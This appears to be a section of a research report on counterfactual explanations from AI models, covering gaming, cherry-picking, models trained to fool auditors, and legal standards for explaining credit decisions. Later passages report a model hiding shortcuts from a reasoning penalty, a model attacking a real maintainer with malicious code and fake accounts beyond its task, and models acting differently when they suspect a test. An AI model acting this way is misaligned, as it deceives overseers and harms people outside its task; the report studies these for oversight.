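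Pres and colleagues also trained in the other direction, changing a model's behaviour to fit its explanations. When they trained a model to follow its stated rules for handling harmful requests, its failure rate on a standard safety test fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. A bank could likewise train its model to approve applicants at the income the model had quoted. This would make the explanation valid, but only by changing the bank's lending policy.

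## Can these explanations be gamed?

An explanation can be valid and minimal and still mislead. An applicant may make exactly the change it describes without becoming more likely to repay a loan. A bank may have chosen it from several true explanations because it leaves out something the bank would rather not disclose. If developers reward a language model for its explanations, the model may learn to earn the reward without explaining anything.

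### Applicants who change only what the model measures

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. If a school selected pupils by this measure, it would soon attract families who had bought books without reading them, as Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues point out in *Strategic Classification* (2015). They call this gaming, which means gaining an unintended advantage without breaking any rules.

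They describe it as a game with two moves. The school publishes its rule, and each family then decides whether to change its data, at a known cost. Admission counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so getting from one to the other is worth 2. A rejected family's best plan is to find the *y* that solves

minimise *c*(*x*, *y*) subject to *f*(*y*) = admit,

and to change its data to *y* if that costs less than 2. This is the formula for a minimal counterfactual explanation, with the family's cost as the distance. A provider that computes the smallest change by a realistic measure of effort therefore also works out the gamer's best move.

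The school can counter gaming by requiring more books. Suppose books cost $5 each, a place is worth $500 to any family, and the school wants families that owned more than 150 books before anyone knew the rule. No family will buy 100 books or more, since that would cost at least as much as the place is worth. If the school requires 250, families with more than 150 will buy the rest and get in, and the others won't. The school gets the pupils it wanted, but a family with 160 books has spent $450 on 90 books that it may never read. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, warn that defences against gaming can place an undue burden on applicants.

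Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for setting the decision threshold when gaming has a simple cost, like the price of books. They tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming. They prove that for general cost functions, finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard. They also argue that secrecy is not a lasting defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Minimal counterfactual explanations make the rules easier to infer, since each one reveals a point on the decision boundary.

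In this game, every change a family makes counts as gaming. The school scores well only if it judges families as they were before they responded, so if a child read the new books and did better, crediting that improvement would count as a mistake. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes such improvement from gaming, which changes only the prediction.

### When the smallest change is the easiest to fake

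Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, attribute gaming to a mismatch between features and actions. A lender that asks for a change in a feature usually has one way of making it in mind, but there may be others. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, describe somebody who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit score.

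Asking for the smallest change makes gaming easier when the distance reflects effort and some feature takes less effort to fake than to earn, because the search will then tend to select that feature. The gamer also learns exactly how much to change it. Filtering for actionable features doesn't help, since people can change any feature they can fake.

König and colleagues measured the effect in simulations, each with 200 people and repeated ten times. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from causes of skill, such as a degree, and signs of it, such as the number of code changes a person has posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Ordinary counterfactual explanations and Karimi's causal recourse both recommended only that applicants adjust their GitHub profiles. The employer's model then accepted them, but almost none had become qualified. The same happened in a simulation of Covid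 screening. In a third simulation, where every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse led to real improvement only about half the time, because it aimed for a predicted chance of just 50%.

Minimality is harmless, or even welcome, when people can change only things that matter, because the smallest change is then the one that makes a real difference with the least effort.

The problem is worse with text, because the distance between two texts is measured by the words changed, not the effort needed to make the change true. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a model replaced the biology degree on a CV with one in computer science. This is a very small edit, but an applicant would need years of study to make it honestly and only seconds to make it dishonestly. König and colleagues mention a subtler tactic, in which an applicant adds keywords that qualified people tend to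 use. Employers can't verify keywords the way they can verify a degree. If a language model does the screening, an applicant with access to a similar model can also test many versions of her CV before sending one.

König and colleagues' own remedy changes what the search looks for. It finds the cheapest action *a* that makes the person qualified with at least a chosen probability γ:

minimise cost(*a*) subject to P(qualified after *a*) ≥ γ.

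Only causes of the outcome can satisfy this condition, so the advice no longer includes the GitHub profile and is instead to get a degree or more experience. Following the advice usually leads to acceptance, although the method does not require this directly. If the model accepts people whose chance of being qualified is above *t*, and it predicts accurately after people have acted, then the probability of acceptance is at least (γ − *t*)/(1 − *t*). With γ = 0.95 and *t* = 0.5, this minimum is 90%.

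Improvement-focused advice requires more of people, and it depends on causal knowledge that König and colleagues admit is rarely available. It also does little to help someone contest a decision. If a model rates somebody as a Covid risk partly because of their country of origin, the advice would be to get vaccinated, with no mention of the country.

### Advice that stops working once people follow it

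If many rejected applicants inflate their GitHub activity, it stops being a sign of skill. The employer's next model will learn this from the new data and ignore the feature, so people who followed the advice get rejected again. König, Fokkema and their co-authors call advice *performatively valid* if it still works after the retraining it causes. The studies of retraining by Rawal and others looked at outside changes, such as new data from another year, whereas here the explanations themselves move the decision boundary.

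Even honest effort can fail this way. In one constructed example, half the applicants for a job have a degree. Each applicant also has a level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the employer can't see. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree only the qualified are.

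The model accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. It therefore accepts everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. The people it rejects all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. Its advice to them is to get a degree, but this qualifies only those with an autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, or 18% of them (0.10/0.55). Once these new graduates make up a fifth of the data, the qualified share among people with a degree falls from 55% to 43%. The next model then rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start.

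The degree was a real cause of being qualified, but the advice failed because the employer had used GitHub activity to decide who needed it, and so had picked out people with low autonomy. König, Fokkema and their co-authors prove that advice limited to causes stays valid under certain conditions, for example if the hidden influences are drawn afresh each time or simply add to the effects of the other features.

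The researchers compared three kinds of advice in five artificial settings and one based on real college grades. After retraining on a mixture of old and new data, the acceptance rate in the college setting fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed ordinary counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. For people who had followed improvement-focused advice, it stayed the same in every setting. The researchers had deliberately made the non-causal feature easier to change, so these results show what can happen where faking is easy, but not how common that is.

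Avasarala and colleagues try to design the model and the advice together. In their model, a person's score is a weighted sum of features, and the cost of a change grows with its square. If the features don't affect one another, the best change to feature *k* is

*a*ₖ = κ*w*ₖ / (2*c*ₖ),

where *w*ₖ is the feature's weight, *c*ₖ is how costly it is to change, and κ is how readily people respond. If dummy accounts carry the same weight as paying off debt but cost a tenth as much, the advice will call for ten times as much of them. Retraining on the resulting data lowers the weight on dummy accounts, which makes them less attractive in the next round. Avasarala and colleagues prove that, if people don't respond too strongly, repeated retraining settles on a model that stays the same when trained on the behaviour it provokes. On credit data, taking causes into account reduced the incentive to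 manipulate features that don't affect repayment.

### Explanations chosen for the bank's benefit

A bank that expects people to act on its explanations can also choose them for profit. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, assume that a loan is worth a customer's chance of repaying minus a fixed cost, say 0.80. Suppose a refused customer has a chance of 0.70. She could reach 0.81 with a little effort or 0.90 with more, and getting the loan would be worth either effort to her. If the bank gave a minimal explanation, it would tell her how to reach 0.81 and gain 0.01. Under Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's approach, it would tell her how to reach 0.90 and gain 0.10.

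A bank can limit the number of different explanations it gives out, so that nobody can reconstruct its whole policy from them. Finding the most profitable set of explanations is NP-hard, but repeatedly adding the most useful one guarantees at least 63% of the best possible result. On loan and credit card data, this method earned the bank more than minimum-cost explanations did. The bank earns still more when it can also adjust its decisions, partly by refusing people it would otherwise have accepted. For example, accepting a customer with a 0.82 chance of repaying is worth 0.02, but refusing her is worth 0.10 if the refusal would lead her to raise that chance to 0.90.

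Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the larger effort probably serves the customer's long-term interests too. It may, but she makes that effort without knowing that a smaller change would have been enough. They also assume in their calculation that anyone who changes her features really becomes more likely to repay, which rules out gaming. On the credit card data, the most profitable set of explanations left out people over 60 until the researchers required explanations for every age group.

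Barocas and colleagues see this power to choose as a general problem. An explanation has to omit most of the model, and the decision maker chooses which parts. For instance, a bank could explain how to qualify for a loan at the interest rate that suits the bank best, and the applicant might never learn that they could have qualified for a cheaper one.

The choice can also hide discrimination. Suppose the invented bank adds 22 points for living in certain postcodes, and the applicant who scores 78 lives elsewhere. Either $11,000 more income or a move to one of those postcodes would flip her refusal, but the bank tells her only about the income. That explanation is true, and running the model would confirm it, but it misleads her about how the bank decides. If postcodes closely track ethnicity, the bank has left out the fact that might have led her to complain.

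Insisting on the smallest change wouldn't help the applicant. With four features, the raise has a Gower's distance of 0.0275 and the move to another postcode 0.25, so the bank can truthfully say it reported the smallest change that flips the decision. If the bank instead counts how many features change, the two answers tie and it can report either. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations built around whatever is easiest to change may conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race.

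### Catching a provider that picks and chooses

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, surveyed how providers could adapt explanations to their own benefit, and urged researchers to study the risk before such methods spread. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking. They define an explanation as cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the provider's real criterion.

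A provider can game these explanations by looking at the candidates before announcing a criterion for choosing among them. In one example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary contract and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. The decision would flip if she were a man with an income of €28,000. It would also flip if she were 31 and had a permanent contract and an income of €26,000. The first explanation changes two features and the second changes three, so a provider that prefers sparse explanations should give the first, which mentions gender. But the second is slightly closer by straight-line distance on rescaled features, at 1.025 against 1.044. Both criteria are standard, so an auditor who sees only the announced one has no reason to object.

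In an experiment with census data, Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider that ran DiCE ten times per person and avoided any answer that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code could see that the provider often didn't return the closest answer when it claimed to. When the provider instead claimed to return the answer with the fewest changes, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, but eight of the first 100 had a better answer that the provider had passed over.

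Random variation also makes manipulation hard to detect. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with and without a ban on changing sensitive features, using many random seeds. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the runs with the ban changed fewer features on average than the runs without it. An auditor who looks only at the quality of the explanations could therefore easily take the manipulated set for the better one. The researchers recommend setting a standard procedure in advance rather than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

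An auditor who can run the model has a simpler way to test a feature she already suspects. She can change the applicant's postcode, leave everything else alone and see whether the decision flips. The applicant usually can't do this. A bank could give the applicant a longer and more varied list of explanations, but Barocas and colleagues point out that enough explanations would reveal the whole model, which is why companies are unlikely to offer such a list.

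### Models trained to look fair

A dishonest provider can also tamper with the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks that seem to offer everyone equally difficult recourse, but offer one group easier recourse when a small fixed change, called δ, is added to their data. In their illustration, an auditor finds similar recourse for men and women, but if the bank adds half a year to a man's age before running the search, the search returns a much easier change.

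The trick works against search methods that improve an answer step by step and can get stuck in a local minimum. Training has two stages:

1. Find a small δ, and a model that is accurate on the original data, such that adding δ to the data of the favoured group tends to flip their unfavourable predictions.
2. Keep δ fixed and adjust the model so that the search finds equally distant answers for both groups when it starts from their real data, but a close one when it starts from the favoured group's data plus δ.

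One test used 99 features of American communities to predict violent crime, and the desired prediction was low risk. The table shows the average distance of the changes that four search methods found.

| Search method | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Other communities, starting with δ added | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| Wachter, with extra sparsity | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
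| Guided by typical cases | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |

With Wachter's method, an auditor would see a difference of 0.37 between the groups and probably conclude that the model was fair. The manipulated model was also about as accurate as an ordinary one, at 80.9% compared with 81.2%. On German credit data, which has only seven features to search, adding δ roughly halved the distances.

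The deception depends on the method returning larger changes than necessary. The close answers are just as valid for the communities' real data, because validity depends only on the model's decision about the changed input. A thorough search would therefore have found a change of 1.76 or less on average, where Wachter's method reported 35.31. The audit compared two numbers that were poor measures of the smallest changes. Slack and colleagues call for explanations that are guaranteed to be optimal, like those that Ustun's solver gives for linear models. For large neural networks, such guarantees can be very hard to compute.

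Slack and colleagues also tested simpler defences. Adding random noise to the starting point cut the reduction from about 20 times to 1.2 times, though the model's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Searching over fewer features helped with little loss of accuracy. Smaller models were also harder to manipulate, but the accuracy of the smallest dropped from about 80% to 72%. These results assume that whoever manipulates the model knows which search method the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues think this is realistic because auditors often publish their tests, but did not check whether a model built to fool one method would also fool another.

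### Answers that pass the test and inform nobody

A language model can do well on a test of its explanations without revealing anything about its decisions. The condition for validity, *f*(*x′*) = *y′*, doesn't include the original input. Any house that a model prices above $1.5 million is a valid answer for every house it prices below that, so a model could memorize one mansion and score 100% on validity. o3 tends to propose the largest house in the dataset, which comes close to this. A closeness test on its own has the opposite weakness, because a model can get a perfect score by returning the text unchanged.

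Combining the tests is better but still leaves gaps. Adding "but I loved it" to the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" may well flip the verdict. The addition makes up four of the new text's fifteen words, so its closeness is 0.73, the same as for the edit that replaced three of the review's complaints with praise. But those four words would probably flip most negative reviews, so they don't show what made this one negative.

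Researchers could detect such stock answers by shuffling them, so that each house is paired with the answer the model gave for a different house. The average distance between house and answer should rise clearly if the model tailors its answers, but it would not change if the model always proposes the same mansion. For text, researchers could take the words the model proposed adding to one negative review, add them to a hundred others, and count how many verdicts flip.

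A model need not intend any of this. Training strengthens whatever earns the reward, so Cheah and colleagues checked whether their models had started copying out large parts of the question. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

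The result concerns reasoning that a model writes before answering, so it applies only partly to counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual is a claim that anyone with access to the model can test. If developers reward valid answers and check them in a fresh context, a model can't get the reward by omitting information, because the change it names must still flip the decision.

The check doesn't constrain which of several valid changes the model names. Suppose developers penalise explanations that mention sex or postcode, perhaps because such explanations alarm customers. A model could avoid the penalty by always naming a valid change to income, while its decisions depended on postcode as much as before. This is an inference from Google's result, which did not involve counterfactual explanations, but the incentive is similar because the penalty applies to mentioning the behaviour rather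 than to the behaviour itself.

### Telling incapacity from intent

A model that gives a misleading counterfactual may be unable to identify a better one. To show that it misled somebody on purpose, researchers would need evidence that it could identify the more informative change and withheld that change for a reason.

The experiments by Mayne, Madsen, Dehghanighobadi, Kalyvas and their colleagues do not show models gaming their explanations, and none were designed to test for it. The prompts gave the models no obvious reason to hide anything, and the errors look like inability. When Mayne and colleagues asked DeepSeek to predict its own decisions step by step, it tried but often got them wrong. A model hiding its decision boundary might behave the same way, but poor self-prediction is enough to explain the result.

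Small datasets would suit a direct test. Researchers could pick cases in which changing either income or postcode flips a model's decision. They would first ask the model, in separate conversations, what it would decide after each change, and keep only the cases where it predicted both flips correctly. This would rule out inability to predict the flips as the reason for leaving one out. They would then ask the model for an explanation under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one stating that the bank will face a lawsuit if postcodes are found to affect decisions. If the model mentioned postcodes much less often under the second set, while its answers stayed just as valid, it would be selecting what to disclose.

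A bank could produce the same pattern by telling its model never to mention postcodes. An outsider who sees only the explanations couldn't tell whether the model, its training or the bank's instructions had kept the postcode out.

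## What can an overseer conclude from such an explanation?

An overseer who can run the model, such as an auditor or a regulator, can check its explanation by running the changed input and seeing whether the decision flips. Each result supports a fairly narrow conclusion, as with the 60-year-old heart patient whose rating switches from high to low risk when his blood pressure falls from 135 to 110.

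| The model's answer | Result of the run | What follows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pressure of 110 | Flips | The rating is sensitive to this change, for this patient | Whether a smaller change would do, and whether cholesterol matters too |
| A 30-year-old woman with a pressure of 80 and very low cholesterol | Flips | The model doesn't rate everyone as high risk | Which of the four changes mattered |
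| A pressure of 125 | Doesn't flip | The model's account is wrong | Whether a lower pressure would flip the rating |

If the rating switches only once as the pressure falls, the run shows that it switches below 125. The failed answer doesn't show that blood pressure is irrelevant or that the model meant to mislead anyone.

None of these results shows that the other features don't matter, and even a direct test of another feature can miss its effect. Suppose the invented bank secretly adds 10 points for men. Changing the recorded sex of the applicant who scores 78 would raise her score only to 88, so the bank would still refuse her, and an auditor who stopped there might clear the bank. But if her income were $50,000, she would score 98 and the bank would refuse her, while a man with the same data would score 108 and get the loan.

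A suspected feature is therefore easiest to detect at an input just short of the decision boundary, where even a weak effect flips the decision. At 98 points, any feature worth two or more points will flip it. Finding the smallest change already requires finding such an input, because confirming that $51,000 is the smallest sufficient amount means checking that $50,000 is too little.

### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

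Running the model on one changed input tests one answer. To find out whether a model's explanations are informative in general, researchers check whether reading them helps people predict the model's decisions on other inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proposed this test for explanations in ordinary language.

The strongest evidence for self-explanations is still the study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in which explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors that other models made when predicting decisions on 7,000 pairs of cases. The reduction averaged 43% on a diabetes dataset but 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should spare, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations didn't help at all.

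Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that decides inconsistently. The researchers estimated that a guesser who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely decision would remove 78% of the errors, while the model's explanations removed 36%. For Gemma 3 27B the figures were 91% and 35%, so better explanations could remove many more errors.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The original explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, the originals removed 35.9% of the errors and the substitutes removed 31.7%. Mayne, Kang and their co-authors see this as evidence of privileged access. It may be, but the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Readers seem to benefit mostly from a sensible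 account of why someone might decide that way, which another capable model can also write.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five guessers. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it made the car swerve into the men. An overseer who read only the explanation would think that the model avoids intervening, and would have no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

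Such cases don't seem to be part of a general pattern of hiding bias. On the income task, explanations were more often misleading when the changed feature was education or occupation, but not when it was sex, race or age. However, the models had no clear incentive to mislead, and Mayne, Kang and their co-authors leave open how reliable explanations would be if the models had one. They also warn that good average performance may not be enough where safety is critical.

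Explanations seem to help people less than they helped the AI guessers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The volunteers then predicted its answer to an altered version of each question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could well be chance with 100 questions for each of seven kinds of alteration. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the added confidence may come from seeing the question a second time, but the combination is still worrying, because an overseer who feels surer without being more accurate may skip the check that would have exposed a mistake.

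AI judges given the same kind of task improved much more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. But they are poor substitutes for people. On the questions the volunteers answered, the AI judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion that the altered question tested directly, and badly when it gave a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the new answer. One volunteer read that carrying mail was less dangerous than certain other jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. A counterfactual explanation has an advantage here because it gives a specific change and result that somebody can test.

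### A procedure for checking

An overseer with access to the model could check a self-generated counterfactual in five steps:

1. Before asking for anything, choose the distance measure, the features that may change, the number of runs and the flip rate that counts as a pass. This prevents anyone from picking a criterion afterwards to suit a favoured answer.
2. Ask for several answers in separate conversations, some with a request for the smallest change and some without. In the tabular experiment, answers to the open request nearly always flipped the decision and most of the others fell short, so together they can show roughly where the boundary is.
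3. Run each answer in fresh contexts, because a visible earlier conversation can sway the decision. Run the original input equally often.
4. Shrink the answers that pass by moving each changed feature back towards its original value, and confirm the final version with new runs.
5. Change features that the model did not mention, including protected ones such as sex and ethnicity. Do this both at the original input and just short of the boundary.

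Repeated runs matter because a language model's decisions can vary. Suppose the bank's model refuses an application every time, but approves the changed version in 27 of 30 runs. The observed flip rate is 90%, but chance could have raised or lowered it. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for such cases, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

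Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 30, the true rate is between about 74% and 97%. Even ten flips in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. To show that the rate is at least 95%, an overseer would need about 73 runs without a failure.

The overseer can compare these results with the runs on the original input. If the model approves the unchanged application in 12 of 30 runs, its decision was already uncertain, and 27 approvals after the change are weaker evidence that the change flipped it. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same reply every time, so 30 identical runs are hardly more informative than one. In that case, the overseer can reword the question between runs.

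Chance can also mislead an overseer in the last two steps. The smallest change that passes may have passed by luck, so it needs new runs. If she tests 40 unmentioned features with a check that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, she should expect two false alarms, so any feature that seems to matter also needs a second test.

Testing five answers, ten shrinking steps and ten unmentioned features, with 30 runs of each input, takes about 1,100 runs per decision. A bank could afford that for a sample of its refusals, though probably not for all of them. Researchers already rerun models on this scale. The CHIVE pipeline, for example, does so with thousands of edited conversations. The overseer could reduce the total by starting with five runs of each input and doing the rest only where the results are unclear, provided that this rule is also set in advance.

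A passing answer counts only for the version of the model that the overseer tested. If the provider has replaced the model since the decision, the test results apply only to the replacement.

### Why ask the model at all?

Anyone who can carry out these steps could skip the second and search without the model's suggestions. *Would this change your answer?* likewise concedes that, in its own tests of prediction, anyone with access to the model could simply run the counterfactual.

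For a small table, the objection is right, because a program can run all 1,600 houses and find the minimum without asking the model for a suggestion. For text it is weaker, because there are billions of ways to replace two words in a short film review, and most of them are useless. A single reply from the model gives the search a starting point, and a bad suggestion wastes only the runs needed to reject it. Since explanations by other models were nearly as informative, an overseer could also ask a second model for candidates, which might include features that the first one left out.

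Often nobody outside the provider can rerun the model. A refused applicant usually can't, nor can a clinician whose hospital system shows her only the rating and the explanation. For them, a self-generated counterfactual is a hypothesis about what the model would do, and how likely it is to be true depends partly on how they ask. A clinician who asked one of the models in the tabular experiment for the smallest change would more likely than not have received a false answer. Asking for any change would usually have given her a true answer, but one too extreme to guide treatment.

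An overseer can still treat the model's explanation as a hypothesis and use it to decide what to ask next. If the model names blood pressure as the change that would flip its decision, she can ask the hospital to rerun the case with a pressure of 110. That request is much easier to meet than a general demand to explain the system.

### What a model says and what it does

An overseer can learn more by changing the situation than by asking the model to judge it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the test.

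That reasoning suggests that the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this counterfactual in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. They started from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

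With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. A section that explicitly told it not to attack greatly reduced attacks, but 3 of 25 runs still ended in one. The Wilson interval for that rate is about 4% to 30%.

An overseer who relied on the model's answers would have concluded that better information about the maintainer would prevent the attack. The replays showed that this information changed what the model said about the attack but not its behaviour, whereas an explicit ban mostly worked. This case shows that a model can judge a situation correctly when questioned and still act against that judgement during a long task. It didn't test self-generated counterfactuals, because the researchers did not ask Mythos 5 which change would have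 stopped it.

Other models showed the same gap as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended somewhat on the question, since the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Replays can also mislead because a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it was too aware that the setting was simulated. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 but more often suspected an alignment test, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. An auditor who sends a bank's model a hundred nearly identical applications could face the same problem. Mixing them with ordinary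 applications would make the test harder to recognise.

### Would an unchecked explanation satisfy the law?

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically assessed her credit. The firm's explanation included a score that suggested very good credit. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible.

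The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to describing a counterfactual explanation. "Could be appropriate" is weaker than a duty. But "to what extent" makes the size of the change relevant, and an answer that changes every feature to its maximum barely addresses that.

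The model's unchecked explanation would be a poor way to meet this standard. If the change it names doesn't flip the decision, the explanation misdescribes the procedure, much as the Austrian customer's good score did. A counterfactual confirmed to flip the decision could be a useful part of the explanation, but the person also needs to know which of her data the system used and how.

The ruling also makes checking more practical. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority with that kind of access might be able to have the bank's model run, which an applicant can't do.

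Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. People significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Even a valid self-generated counterfactual would not meet this requirement on its own, because it doesn't describe the system's role alongside the bank's staff. Unless someone checked the counterfactual, the bank would also have no good grounds for presenting it as one of the main elements of the decision.

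The right's starting date is less clear. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment moved the obligations for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, separate from the main obligations for high-risk systems, which suggests that it already applies. A bank could reply that a right tied to high-risk systems has little effect until the rules for those systems apply. Until a court or the legislature settles the point, it is safer to act as if the right already exists.

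In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to an adverse-action notice giving the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and forbids omitting any factor that was a principal reason. A lender that copies a model's own explanation into the notice without checking it has no basis for believing that the notice meets either requirement.

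Checking that the change flips the decision would not be enough, because the law requires the reasons for a refusal, and the smallest change that reverses it may not be one of them. Suppose another applicant at the invented bank earns $47,000, has just started her job and has two open debts. She scores 94 + 0 − 6 = 88. On Gower's distance, the smallest change that gets her the loan is $6,000 more income. But suppose people who only just qualify earn $42,000 on average, with five years in the job and three debts. Her income is already $5,000 above their average. Her short time in the job holds her back, because she gets 25 points fewer for it than they do.

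Under one method the commentary accepts, a lender compares an applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the minimum. By that method, her notice should mention her short time in the job, although the valid and minimal counterfactual mentions only income. A lender using a language model would have no table of points to compare, so it would have to estimate each factor's effect, for instance by running the model on many altered applications.
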